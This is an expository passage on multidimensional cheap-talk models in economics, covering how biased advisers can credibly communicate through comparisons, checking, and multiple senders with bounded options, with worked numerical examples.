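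A fixed handicap works for gaps below 1/2. For larger gaps, the adviser's rule must also give the two issues different weights. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, the adviser has a bias of 1 on the first issue and 1/4 on the second, which is just enough to prevent any communication about the second issue alone. The adviser is far too biased to be credible on the first issue alone, but adding that issue to the discussion lets it credibly say whether θ₂ is above or below 0.16 + 0.11θ₁. The estimates of (θ₁, θ₂) are then (0.49, 0.61) for "above" and (0.54, 0.11) for "below". The adviser cares so much about the first issue that a small loss there offsets a large gain on the second.

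When the adviser cares more about errors on one issue than on the other, a larger bias makes it harder for comparisons to remain credible. With a bias of 1/2 on both issues, some comparison remains credible as long as neither issue's weight is more than three times the other's. With a bias of 1, the limit is 5/3. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove more generally that, for given biases, comparisons remain credible if asymmetries in preferences or prior expectations are small enough, apart from exceptional cases. Levy and Razin base their objection on the reverse case, in which the asymmetry is fixed and the bias keeps growing.

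Having many issues helps again, because some of them are likely to be similar. Suppose an adviser has a bias of 1 on every issue and weights that range from 0.1 to 1. If no two weights were close enough to allow a comparison, each would be at most 3/5 of the next larger one. Starting from 1, the sixth weight would be below 0.08, outside the range. So the adviser can credibly compare at least two of any six issues. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that the same argument works for any bounded range of preferences and distributions, if the issues are independent and there are enough of them. A liberal and a conservative who disagree about everything can therefore learn something from each other if they discuss enough subjects.

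This guarantee covers only one credible comparison between two of the issues, which may not be the ones the decision-maker cares about most. The decision-maker also has to know the adviser's weights and biases well enough to identify those two issues.

### An adviser whose motives are known

Chakraborty and Harbaugh's 2010 paper, *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, drops the symmetry conditions. The adviser may care a thousand times more about one issue than another, or want a high estimate on one and a low estimate on the other. The paper instead assumes that the adviser has state-independent preferences, that the decision-maker knows them exactly, and that the decision-maker's action is its best estimate of each coordinate of the state. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that if there are also at least two dimensions and the adviser's utility is continuous, there is always an equilibrium in which the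 adviser's message affects the estimates.

Suppose there are two dimensions, so the possible states form a region of the plane. A straight line through a chosen point inside the region divides it in two, and the adviser says which side the state is on. The decision-maker then estimates the state as the average on that side. For most lines, the adviser prefers one of the two estimates and would always name that side. As the line turns about the chosen point, the two estimates move continuously, and after half a turn they have swapped places. An adviser that preferred side A at the start must therefore prefer side B at the end, so at some angle in between it likes both estimates equally and has no reason to lie.

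In one dimension the argument fails, because the dividing line is a single point and can't be turned.

The proof for more than two dimensions uses the Borsuk-Ulam theorem from topology. The dividing line becomes a plane, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, and each way of tilting it corresponds to a point on a sphere. Opposite points give the same plane with the names of its sides swapped, so the difference between the adviser's two payoffs has opposite signs at opposite points. The theorem implies that any continuous function with this property must be zero somewhere on the sphere, and that with N dimensions, N − 1 such functions must all be zero at the same point. One function is enough for an adviser with known motives, and the others are useful when the motives are uncertain.

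### The news network worked out

The news network from *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* gains 4a₁ + a₂ when its audience rates the seriousness of two scandals at a₁ and a₂. Suppose the true values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and draw a line with slope s through the centre of the square:

θ₂ = 1/2 + s(θ₁ − 1/2).

The average state below the line is (1/2 + s/6, 1/4 + s²/12), and the average state above it is (1/2 − s/6, 3/4 − s²/12). By saying "below" instead of "above", the network raises the first estimate by s/3 and lowers the second by 1/2 − s²/6. The first change is worth four times as much per unit, so the network is indifferent if

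4s/3 = 1/2 − s²/6, or s² + 8s − 3 = 0.

The positive solution is s = √19 − 4, which is about 0.36. The estimates are then about (0.44, 0.74) if the network's message is "above" and (0.56, 0.26) if it is "below". Both are worth 2.5 to the network.

In effect, the network plays up one scandal or the other. Playing up the first raises the audience's estimate of its seriousness only from 0.50 to 0.56, because the audience knows the network likes that story. Playing up the second raises the estimate of that one's seriousness from 0.50 to 0.74. The audience learns much more about the second scandal, in which the network has less at stake. The average squared error falls by 69 per cent for the second scandal but only 4 per cent for the first.

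A political campaign that wants a high estimate of its own candidate and a low estimate of the rival can also communicate credibly. If its utility is 4a₁ − a₂, the pairs of estimates its messages produce must lie on an upward-sloping line, so any message that makes its own candidate look better must also improve the rival's image, and an attack on the rival must make both look worse. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that researchers have observed this pattern in political and product advertising.

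The network can also send much more detailed messages. By the same argument, a line can divide each side into two parts whose estimates are worth the same to the network. The old estimate is a weighted average of the two new ones, and utility is linear, so the old value of 2.5 is the same weighted average of the two new values. Since the new values are equal, each must also be 2.5. The network is now indifferent among four messages, and dividing again gives eight, then sixteen.

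With enough divisions, some message will produce an estimate as close as one likes to any possible point on the line 4a₁ + a₂ = 2.5. This is what Chakraborty and Harbaugh mean when they say that an adviser with linear preferences can reveal almost all information on N − 1 of N dimensions. The remaining dimension is the adviser's own payoff. No amount of talk from the network changes the audience's expectation of 4θ₁ + θ₂, because if a message raised it, the network would always choose that message.

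Advisers whose preferences depend on the facts can do this only in special cases, as Battaglini had noted. One such case is when two issues have uniformly distributed values, θ₁ and θ₂, and the adviser is equally biased on both. The adviser could then report the exact difference between θ₁ and θ₂, because their expected sum is 1 whatever the difference is.

### When the adviser gains from talking

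The network gets 2.5 with or without communication, since the audience's initial estimates of 1/2 and 1/2 are also worth 2.5 to it. Other advisers gain or lose, depending on the shape of their indifference curves. In equilibrium, all the estimates the adviser can produce lie on one such curve, and the decision-maker's initial estimate is a weighted average of them. If the adviser prefers a mixture of extremes to the middle (its utility is quasiconvex), the initial estimate lies on a lower curve and the adviser gains from talking. If it prefers the middle, it would have been better off saying nothing. The gain or loss is the same whatever the facts turn out to be, since every message is worth the same to the adviser.

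A seller with two products usually gains by saying which is better. Suppose the products' qualities and the buyer's value of walking away are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and only the buyer knows the value of walking away. The buyer purchases the product with the higher expected quality if that quality exceeds the value of walking away. Without communication, each product has an expected quality of 1/2, so the chance of a sale is 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, that product's expected quality is 2/3, and so is the chance of a sale. The buyer's average payoff also rises, from 0.625 to 0.722. The seller doesn't care which product the buyer takes, so has no reason to name the wrong one.

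In an auction, whether the seller gains from comparing an object's attributes depends on the number of bidders. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a seller who knows the strengths of an object's two attributes, and bidders who differ in which attribute they value more. Saying which attribute is stronger attracts some bidders and puts off others, so it raises revenue only if enough bidders are left to compete for the object. In their example, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the seller's expected revenue is 0.50 without communication. With communication, it is 0.44 for two bidders, 0.50 for three and 0.53 for four.

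Better information can even hurt a group that receives it. In a model of a jury that must be unanimous, some jurors care whether the defendant is technically guilty and others whether the defendant deserves punishment. The defence lawyer credibly emphasises the more favourable aspect. In the uniform case this reduces the chance of a conviction from 25 to 22 per cent, and jurors of both kinds do worse on average than if the lawyer had said nothing. Although each juror votes more sensibly, the verdict also depends on the votes of jurors with different concerns.

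Lipnowski and Ravid later worked out how much an adviser with state-independent preferences can gain in general, including when the action isn't just an estimate. They found that such an adviser becomes credible by making its most self-serving messages less informative. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for neither. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if it is at least 3/4 likely to be the good one, and is indifferent at exactly 3/4.

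If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. But in one equilibrium, it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right 3/4 of the time, which makes the lawmaker indifferent about following it, and the lawmaker does so half the time. Recommending either reform is therefore worth 1 to the think tank, which would get nothing if it stayed silent.

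The think tank would do better if it could commit to the same rule in advance. The lawmaker could then follow every recommendation of reform 2, and the think tank's average payoff would be 5/3. Without commitment, an adviser can combine only outcomes that it values equally. Lipnowski and Ravid use this restriction to calculate the highest payoff an adviser can get from cheap talk in any such game. They also extend the rotating-line argument beyond Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model, showing that with at least three possible states, an adviser with state-independent preferences can convey some information, though this may not change the decision-maker's choice.

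### What happens if the motives are misjudged

The adviser's indifference between messages makes these equilibria possible, but it is also their weakness. *Robust Communication* (2025) notes that such an adviser has no incentive to be honest. It tells the truth only because no other message would be better for it.

Suppose the audience interprets the network's messages believing that it values the scandals at 4 to 1, but the true ratio is slightly different.

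| True rates | Value of playing up the first scandal | Value of playing up the second | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1.94 | 2.06 | always plays up the second |
| 4 to 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | is indifferent |
| 5 to 1 | 3.06 | 2.94 | always plays up the first |

The size of the mistake hardly matters. At 4.04 to 1, the network gains only 0.005 by playing up the first scandal, but it gains this in every state, so it always plays that scandal up. Its messages then contain no information, but the audience still believes them. Someone would have to measure these rates for an AI adviser before a user could rely on the method.

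Rankings by an adviser with squared losses are less sensitive to small errors about the adviser's biases, because that adviser loses something by reversing two issues when one is clearly higher than the other. If the employer believes that the professor's biases are equal when they differ by 0.01, the professor misorders the students about 1 per cent of the time.

*Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008), an earlier version of the 2010 paper, connects the need for known motives to disclosure laws, such as those that make investment advisers reveal conflicts of interest and lobbyists reveal their clients. In one-dimensional models, disclosing a bias often makes communication worse, because an adviser whose bias is in doubt can sometimes convey things that one with a known bias can't. With several dimensions, the decision-maker needs to know the adviser's motives to work out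 which comparisons to trust.

In an online appendix to *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that some communication survives in two cases when the decision-maker is unsure of the adviser's motives. In one, there are more issues than possible sets of motives, or types. Suppose a salesperson gets a high commission on either product 1 or product 2, and the buyer doesn't know which, so the salesperson's utility is either 4a₁ + a₂ + a₃ or a₁ + 4a₂ + a₃. A message that raises the estimate for product 3 by 0.5 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each leaves both types' payoffs unchanged. The Borsuk-Ulam theorem guarantees that some dividing plane makes both types indifferent between the messages for its two sides, because with three dimensions it can set two payoff differences to zero at once. The buyer can therefore learn how product 3 compares with the other two, but the same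 message can't also compare products 1 and 2.

In the other case, the decision-maker is almost certain of the adviser's motives but allows for a few unlikely alternatives. Suppose the network is probably a 4-to-1 type, with a small chance that it is a 5-to-1 type. The unlikely type will always play up the first scandal, so the audience discounts that message a little, and a slightly different dividing line makes the likely type indifferent again. The audience still learns from the likely type, and the unlikely type always gets the response it prefers. Chakraborty and Harbaugh relate this to evidence from Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan that Fox News had a large effect on voting when few viewers expected it to have a conservative bias.

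Both extensions assume a finite list of possible types, so neither covers a decision-maker who thinks the ratio could be anything from 3.9 to 4.1. Chakraborty and Harbaugh leave the general question open. Their results are just as sensitive to the assumption that the adviser's preferences don't depend on the facts at all. Kuzmics and coauthors (2025) studied what happens when the preferences depend on the facts very slightly, in games with only two possible states. Some equilibria disappear, but one always survives that gives the adviser the highest payoff it could have had before. For many dimensions and very large biases, Chakraborty and Harbaugh defend their results by arguing that the temptation to lie becomes arbitrarily small, although Levy and Razin object that it doesn't vanish.

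### Checking some of the claims

Comparisons alone don't help if the decision-maker faces a single yes-or-no choice and the adviser always wants a yes. If a shopper is considering only one phone, for example, the salesperson would say whatever made a sale most likely. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) shows that the salesperson can become informative if the shopper can check even a small part of what matters.

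In Ball and Gao's model, a product has N attributes, each good or bad. The seller knows them all. The buyer hears the seller's message, checks one attribute and then decides whether to buy at a fixed price. In what they call a top-k equilibrium, the seller names the k best attributes without ranking them or saying whether they are good. The buyer picks one of these at random, checks it and buys if it is good.

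The seller has a reason to name the best attributes, because naming a bad one in place of a good one would make the sale less likely. The buyer knows that the sample is flattering but can still learn from it. For instance, if k is 1 and the named attribute is bad, all the others must be bad too.

The price limits how selective the seller can be. In Ball and Gao's numerical example, the product has four attributes, its value to the buyer equals the number of good ones, and every number from zero to four is equally likely. Their theorem then gives the following thresholds.

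| What the seller names | Highest price at which the buyer goes along | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| the best attribute | 1.67 | 80% |
| the best two | 2.00 | 70% |
| the best three | 2.33 | 60% |
| nothing | 3.00 | 50% |

At higher prices, the buyer needs stronger evidence. At a price of 2, if the seller named only the best attribute, the buyer would do better to ignore the recommendation and check one of the other three. Naming more attributes makes the sample less flattering, so the buyer remains willing to follow the advice.

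Both sides can gain from the recommendation. At a price of 1.5, checking the recommended attribute instead of a random one raises the buyer's average payoff from 0.75 to 0.80 and the seller's chance of a sale from 50 to 80 per cent. At the highest price in each row, the seller takes the whole benefit and the buyer does no better than by checking at random. At prices of 1 or less, the buyer would purchase without any evidence. Ball and Gao prove that at prices above 2.33, no equilibrium of any kind lets the seller gain from communication. If the seller in this example could also set the price, it would charge 3 and say nothing useful, because a 50 per cent chance of getting 3 is worth more to it than any other row in the table.

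Similar equilibria exist if the buyer can check several attributes but not all of them, and makes the purchase if enough of the checked attributes are good. Unlike the news network's audience, the buyer doesn't need to know any rate at which the seller trades one attribute for another, only that the seller wants a sale. But the buyer must observe the checked attributes correctly, and the model assumes that all attributes matter equally and are equally likely to be good.

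## The view that a large conflict silences a single adviser

Levy and Razin argue that, outside the cases Chakraborty and Harbaugh identified, a single adviser may be unable to communicate even about a dimension on which it agrees with the decision-maker. News about that dimension usually changes the decision-maker's best guess about others, including the disputed one.

The parent with the video app could run into this problem when asking about accuracy, even though the adviser has no bias on accuracy. The adviser wants more engagement than is best for the child. Suppose children who need strict filtering also tend to do better with a lower engagement setting. A parent who hears that the child needs strict filtering will then turn engagement down too, so the adviser has a reason to understate the need for filtering.

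### How the bias spreads

Let x be the agreed dimension and z the contested one. Suppose the decision-maker's best guess of z is 0.1 times x, and the adviser wants z set 50 higher than the decision-maker does. If the decision-maker believes what it hears about x, a report that is too high by t raises the action by t on x and by 0.1t on z. When z equals its best guess, the adviser's loss is

t² + (0.1t − 50)² = 1.01t² − 10t + 2500.

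This is smallest when t is 4.95, so the adviser overstates x by about 5, even though it has no bias on x. When z differs from its best guess, the adviser exaggerates by slightly more or less, but the average exaggeration is the same. If x revealed nothing about z, the loss would be t² + 2500, and the adviser would tell the truth.

As in one dimension, the decision-maker can't correct for this by subtracting 5 from every report. If z always stays close to its best guess, the game reduces to the one-dimensional one, with a bias about a tenth as large as the bias on z. The table shows how much the adviser can convey if x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100.

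| Bias on z | Resulting bias on x | Most ranges of x the adviser can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 50 | 5 | 3 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 253 or more | 25 or more | 1 (babbling) |

The size of the conflict needed to silence the adviser therefore depends on how strongly the dimensions are related. If the best guess of z were only 0.01 times x, the adviser could still convey some information about x until its bias on z reached about 2,500.

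If the decision-maker could commit to leaving z at its average value whatever it heard about x, the adviser would report x exactly. In a cheap talk game, however, the decision-maker can't commit, so it will use whatever it learns about z. Levy and Razin note that in one dimension, a decision-maker gains nothing from commitment if the conflict is large. A second adviser who reveals z exactly would also solve the problem, since x would then add no information about z. If the second adviser's information is noisy, x may still be informative about z.

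### When the contested dimension takes priority

As the bias grows, the adviser cares less about x relative to z. With a bias of 50, raising z by 1 reduces the adviser's squared loss by 99, about as much as correcting an error of 10 on x. With a bias of 5,000, raising z by 1 reduces the loss about as much as correcting an error of 100, which is the whole range of x.

In the limit, the adviser's preferences become lexicographic, meaning that it compares two actions on z first and considers x only if they are tied on z.

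Such an adviser will use two different messages only if both lead to the same action on z. Otherwise, it would always send the one that led to the higher action on z. When the two actions are the same, it chooses between the messages based on x alone, so the decision-maker can learn only which range x is in. The adviser can therefore communicate only if the values of x can be divided into ranges that all have the same average z.

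This is impossible if the best guess of z is 0.1 times x, because higher ranges of x always have a higher average z. It is possible if z tends to be high when x is near 0 or 100 and low in between. If this pattern is symmetric, the adviser can credibly say whether x is above or below 50, because z has the same average in both halves.

Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2021), in *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions*, derived a condition that shows how tight this restriction already is for finite biases. Suppose an adviser with squared losses and equal weights has a bias of size B. If two equilibrium messages lead to actions that differ by p along the bias and by q at right angles to it, then

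2B|p| ≤ p² + q².

The decision-maker's action after a message is the average of the states in which the adviser sends it. The adviser prefers that message in each of those states and, with squared losses, must also prefer it at their average. Applying this to both messages gives the inequality, which holds for any distribution of the facts. With a bias of 50, two messages that move x by 1 can move z by only about 0.01, and with a bias of 500, by only about 0.001.

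### From a claim of silence to a bound

Levy and Razin changed their claim between their 2004 working paper and the published comment. In the working paper, they say that informative equilibria are "non-generic" when the conflict is large enough. Some can exist, but only under special assumptions, and a small change in the distribution of the facts would eliminate them.

In their 2007 comment, Levy and Razin make a weaker claim. They assume lexicographic preferences from the start and show that the number of different actions in equilibrium has an upper bound. The bound is the number of times the best guess of z, plotted against x, crosses the overall average of z. The line 0.1x crosses once, so only one action is possible and the adviser conveys nothing. The symmetric curve that is high at both ends crosses twice, so it allows up to two actions.

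*Supplement to "On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk"* (Levy and Razin, 2007) extends the bound to a broad family of preferences in which the adviser has an ideal point, including squared losses. If the curve crosses k times and the bias is large enough, the decision-maker takes one of k actions with probability arbitrarily close to 1. With one crossing, the decision-maker therefore almost always takes the same action. With more crossings, the theorem limits communication but doesn't rule it out.

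The working paper's stronger claim depends on the mistaken assumption that, when the bias is very large, an adviser who observes the point halfway between two equilibrium actions must be indifferent between them. That would be true if the actions were exactly tied on the contested dimension. But with a very large bias, even a tiny difference on that dimension can make up for a substantial difference on the agreed one.

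For example, suppose two issues have independent values, θ₁ and θ₂, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The adviser gives them equal weight but has a bias four times as large on the first as on the second. The working paper's theorem implies that this adviser conveys nothing if its bias is large enough. Yet it can credibly say whether θ₂ is above or below a line close to

θ₂ = 0.095 + θ₁/4,

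which runs parallel to the bias vector. The estimates are then about (0.47, 0.61) for "above" and (0.59, 0.12) for "below", and 4a₁ + a₂ is 2.5 for both.

The point halfway between these estimates lies above the line, so if the two estimates were exactly tied, an adviser who observed a state just above the line would prefer to say "below". With a bias of 50, the "above" estimate has to lie only about 0.0013 further along the bias to correct this, and moving the line by about a thousandth is enough. Larger biases require even smaller adjustments. *Strategic information transmission despite conflict* finds more generally that, with uniformly distributed facts, quadratic preferences and only two messages, an adviser may reveal credible information whatever its bias.

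### How similar the issues have to be

Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result about small differences between issues assumes a fixed bias, while Levy and Razin let the bias grow. Both results can be right, because the difference an adviser can tolerate shrinks as its bias grows.

Two uniformly distributed issues with the same bias b show how fast this happens. Suppose the adviser cares more about errors on one issue than on the other. The hardest case for honesty is when the issue it cares about more has a value of 0 and the other a value of 1. The adviser must prefer admitting this to leaving both estimates at 1/2, which requires the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller one to be below

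(4b + 1)/(4b − 1).

This gives the limits of 3 and 5/3 that Chakraborty and Harbaugh found for biases of 1/2 and 1. The table's last column extends their argument about discussing many issues, again for weights between 0.1 and 1.

| Bias on every issue | Weights must differ by less than a factor of | Issues needed to guarantee one credible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 6 |
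| 10 | 1.05 | 48 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 462 |

Adding enough independent issues can therefore overcome any given bias, but the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the bias. An employer can learn something from an extremely biased professor only if the list of students is very long or the professor cares about them almost equally.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh accept in their 2010 paper that communication can break down when preferences or prior expectations are too asymmetric. Levy and Razin accept that comparisons can be robust when the conflict is moderate. In one of their examples, the biases are 0.4 and 0.3, which are too large for the adviser to say anything credible about either issue alone, but the adviser can still compare the two.

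### Which dimensions are unrelated

Whether news about x reveals anything about z depends on the direction of the bias and the adviser's weights as well as on the facts. Suppose an adviser has equal biases and equal weights on two issues. The adviser then agrees with the decision-maker about the difference between the two issues' values and disagrees about their sum. News about the difference can reveal something about the sum even when the two values are independent of each other.

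Communication requires only that the average of the contested quantity stay the same whatever the adviser says about the agreed one, which is a weaker condition than full independence. If the state is equally likely to be anywhere in a circle and the weights are equal, this holds for every direction of bias. All chords parallel to the bias vector have their midpoints at the same position along the bias, so learning which chord the state is on doesn't change the best guess of the state's position along the bias. The adviser can then reveal the agreed coordinate exactly, however large its bias. Levy and Razin show that if the weights are unequal, no communication is possible in the circle once the conflict is large enough.

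If two issues have independent normal distributions with the same variance, any two directions at right angles are also independent, so an adviser with equal weights can always report the agreed coordinate exactly. For independent issues with the same distribution, Kazıklı and colleagues found that exact reports are possible for some bias vectors only if the distribution is normal, while for others a symmetric distribution is enough.

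A similar condition appears even when the parties want the same action. *Communicating about Endogenous Issues* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2026) models a manager who knows the ideal budgets for two products and an owner who has time to understand only one figure. They agree on both ideal budgets but not on which errors matter most. If the manager cares only about the total and the owner uses the report to set the first product's budget, the manager will inflate the first product's figure whenever the second product needs more money. The manager can credibly report the ideal total instead.

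In general, Lipnowski and Ravid find that the issues the two sides discuss must be statistically unrelated to those they leave out, and that the adviser must care about the two groups of issues separately. The decision-maker's priorities don't affect which issues can be discussed. The owner may therefore hear only about the total, even if the owner cares far more about the first product.

### Exact and approximate honesty

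Levy and Razin's result seems to contradict the finding that an adviser with state-independent preferences can always communicate about two or more dimensions. As an adviser's bias grows in a fixed direction, its preferences approach state-independence, yet Levy and Razin find that it can become unable to communicate.

The two limits differ in how the adviser breaks ties. In both, messages must be tied on the contested dimension. An adviser with state-independent preferences doesn't care which tied message it sends, so it is willing to follow any reporting rule, but one with lexicographic preferences still cares about x and will follow only a rule that agrees with its preferences about x.

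In the example where the best guess of z is 0.1 times x, an adviser who cares only about z could say whether x is high or low relative to z, using a comparison chosen so that neither answer changes the best guess of z. If the adviser also cared slightly about x, it would sometimes prefer to send the message that gets x right, so this would no longer be an equilibrium.

We can calculate the strength of this temptation for the adviser whose bias is four times as large on the first issue as on the second. As its bias grows, its preferences approach those of the news network that gained 4a₁ + a₂. Suppose the decision-maker interprets its messages as the network's audience did, using a line of slope 0.36 through the centre of the square. The adviser would prefer a line of slope 0.25 through the same point, so it lies when the state falls between the two lines, which happens about 3 per cent of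 the time.

If losses are squared, the adviser gains at most about 0.05 by lying, whatever the size of its bias. If its loss is instead the plain distance between the action and its ideal, the largest gain is about 0.05 divided by twice the bias, or 0.0005 for a bias of 50. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that the gain from lying goes to zero as the bias grows when preferences are based on plain distance. With squared losses, the gain becomes negligible only relative to the bias. The choice of measure changes the size of the gain but not the exact equilibria, because the adviser ranks actions the same way under both.

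An approximate equilibrium is good enough if something else makes the adviser slightly averse to lying. Chakraborty and Harbaugh model this aversion as a small penalty for sending a false message. A penalty above 0.05 on the squared scale would make this adviser honest in every state. Even without the penalty, a decision-maker who believes the adviser loses little, since only 3 per cent of its messages are false.

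But if lying costs nothing and the decision-maker allows for the false messages, the messages stop being informative. The decision-maker's new estimates make "above" slightly better for the adviser on the contested dimension. With a bias of 50, that small advantage outweighs everything the adviser cares about on the agreed dimension, so it says "above" in every state. To communicate, the parties would need a different rule, such as the one based on the off-centre line, and no other rule exists in cases with only one crossing.

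A large bias also leaves little room for error about its direction. If the decision-maker is wrong by one degree, the adviser with a bias of 50 again sends the same message in every state. With such an error, the gain from lying no longer goes to zero as the bias grows, even when losses are plain distances. An arbitrarily small aversion to lying therefore isn't enough to keep the adviser honest.

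## The view that limited options and unknown biases bring the conflict back

Levy and Razin's objection applies to a single adviser. Consulting two advisers avoids it, but Battaglini's construction assumes that the decision-maker can take any action and knows the direction of each adviser's bias. Ambrus and Takahashi limited the available actions and found that the size of the conflict matters again. They argue that this depends on whether the options are bounded, not on how many dimensions the decision has. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, also let the decision-maker be unsure of the biases.

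### When two reports ask for more than the budget

Ambrus and Takahashi describe a policymaker who has to split a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. Two analysts know the best split, but the left-wing analyst wants to spend more than that on education, and the right-wing analyst wants to spend more on the military. Each would take the extra money equally from the other two items.

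If spending could be negative, Battaglini's construction would work. The right-wing analyst would report the education budget, the left-wing analyst would report the military budget, and healthcare would get the rest. Neither analyst could influence the item it wants to inflate.

Suppose that spending can't be negative and that the best split of a budget of 100 is 50 for education, 30 for the military and 20 for healthcare. The left-wing analyst truthfully reports 30 for the military, but the right-wing analyst reports 80 for education. The two reports add up to 110, which is more than the whole budget, so the policymaker can tell that at least one analyst lied but not which. As in one dimension, the policymaker needs a response that rewards neither analyst.

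In this case the policymaker can safely choose a split of 75 for education, 25 for the military and 0 for the third area, because it rewards neither analyst for lying. If the right-wing analyst lied, the military report of 30 is true, and that analyst can gain only if the military gets more than 30. If the left-wing analyst lied, the education report of 80 is true, and that analyst can gain only if education gets more than 80.

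With other biases there may be no safe response. Suppose the left-wing analyst wants to move money from the military to education, and the right-wing analyst wants to move money from healthcare to the military. These biases aren't parallel, so without limits on spending the analysts could still reveal everything. But with limits, suppose the left-wing analyst says all the money should go to healthcare, and the right-wing analyst says it should all go to the military. If the military should get everything, the left-wing analyst lied, and if its bias is large enough it prefers any other split to that one. If healthcare should get everything, the right-wing analyst lied, and with a large enough bias it too prefers any other split to the true one. Every response rewards at least one of these lies, so full revelation is impossible.

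Options can be limited even without legal or physical constraints. If no facts could justify spending more than half the budget on the military, a rational policymaker would never spend that much, and the analysts know that.

### The covering condition

Ambrus and Takahashi turn this reasoning into an exact test. If the true state is θ, an adviser with bias b has the ideal action θ + b. With squared losses and equal weights, the adviser prefers any action less than |b| away from that ideal to the action θ. In two dimensions, these actions fill a disc with the true state on its edge.

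Suppose adviser 1 reports p and adviser 2 reports q. If q is true, adviser 1 lied, so the response must lie outside the disc of radius |b₁| around q + b₁. If p is true, adviser 2 lied, so the response must lie outside the disc of radius |b₂| around p + b₂. For a convex feasible set (one without dents or holes), full revelation is possible if and only if no pair of reports produces discs that together cover the whole set.

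This test does not depend on how likely each state is. Larger biases in the same directions can only make full revelation harder, because each larger disc contains the smaller one. Full revelation is always possible if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance across the feasible set. Battaglini's condition for opposed advisers in one dimension has the same form.

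The simplest two-dimensional case is a disc. Suppose the decision-maker must choose a place within one kilometre of a station to meet two advisers. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is possible if and only if the biases point in exactly the same direction or neither bias is larger than one kilometre.

Smaller biases cause no trouble, because at least one end of a certain diameter of the circle is always a safe response. This diameter is at right angles to the line from the station to q + b₁. Both ends are at least a kilometre from q + b₁, so adviser 1 prefers neither to q. The ends are two kilometres apart, so adviser 2's disc, whose radius is at most one kilometre, can't contain both.

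Suppose adviser 1 wants to meet 1.5 kilometres further west than is best, and adviser 2 wants to meet only 100 metres further north. If the best place is the easternmost point of the circle, adviser 1 prefers every other feasible place to it, so the decision-maker has to choose that point when adviser 2 names it and adviser 1 names another. But if the best place is near the edge, about 50 metres south of the easternmost point, adviser 2 can move the meeting towards its own ideal by naming the easternmost point. A very small bias in one adviser is enough to cause the failure if the other adviser's bias is large.

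Ambrus and Takahashi prove that whenever full revelation is impossible, there are two regions of states such that, in every equilibrium, the action is wrong by at least some fixed amount throughout one region or the other. They don't calculate the size of the loss, which may be small.

### Biases that share a worst action

A feasible set with corners can help elicit the truth. Suppose the video app from the earlier example had only two settings, engagement and privacy, each between 0 and 1, so that the feasible set is a square. If the parent's two advisers have biases of (5, −1) and (1, −3), both want more engagement and less privacy than is best. Whenever their reports conflict, the parent can set engagement to 0 and privacy to 1, the worst corner for both advisers. Neither adviser can then gain by contradicting a colleague who tells the truth, however large the biases are.

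Full revelation fails if the biases are (0.6, −0.6) and (0.1, 0.1). When the best settings are (0, 1), adviser 1 prefers every other combination, so the response must be (0, 1) whenever adviser 2 reports (0, 1), or adviser 1 would gain by lying. But then, if the best settings are (0, 0.95), adviser 2 would report (0, 1) to get more privacy. These two biases are at right angles, which is the ideal case when the options are unlimited.

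In Ambrus and Takahashi's general result for a square or a box, full revelation is possible at any size of bias if there is no dimension on which one adviser wants more and the other wants less. If there is such a dimension and one adviser's bias is larger than 1/2 on every dimension, full revelation is impossible, no matter how small the other adviser's bias is. Full revelation is possible with the parent's original pair of advisers, one biased on engagement and privacy and the other only on accuracy, because they don't want to move any setting in opposite directions.

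Ambrus and Takahashi call two advisers' biases similar if the same feasible action is the worst for both, when actions are ranked by how far they lie in the direction of each adviser's bias. They prove that in a bounded feasible set, full revelation is possible for arbitrarily large biases if and only if the biases are similar. The threat of that shared worst action deters both advisers from misreporting.

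Whether two biases are similar therefore depends on the shape of the feasible set. In a disc, every direction has its own worst point on the edge, so only identical directions are similar. In a square, each corner is the worst point for a quarter of all directions. The same rule applies on a line, where two upward biases share the bottom end as their worst point, but an upward and a downward bias have different worst points.

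When the options are limited to a box, adding dimensions makes it less likely that the two advisers have similar biases. If the directions of their biases are random, the chance that they have the same sign on every dimension is 1/4 in two dimensions, 1/8 in three and about 0.1 per cent in ten. Ambrus and Takahashi show that extra rounds of conversation don't help when the biases are large enough. Without limits on the options, by contrast, Battaglini's construction nearly always works.

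Advisers can still convey some information when full revelation fails. As long as their two biases don't point in exactly opposite directions, both advisers want to move the action in some shared direction. Ambrus and Takahashi divide the states into numbered groups, so that the average state in each higher-numbered group lies further in the opposite direction. Each adviser reports a group number, and the decision-maker acts on the higher one. Advisers who report too high a number get an action they like less, and those who report too low a number change nothing, because the colleague's truthful number is higher. This equilibrium exists no matter how large the biases are, whereas Levy and Razin found that a single adviser can reveal almost nothing.

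### Small discrepancies and distant punishments

When the biases are small, full revelation in a bounded set may depend on the kind of implausible punishment that Battaglini objected to in the one-dimensional case. The decision-maker can deter both advisers by moving the action a long way in almost any direction, because both would find it too far from what they want.

Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also look for robust equilibria, in which a small discrepancy between the reports changes the action only slightly. They find that in a two-dimensional set with a smooth edge, no robust equilibrium has full revelation unless the biases point in exactly the same direction, no matter how small the biases are.

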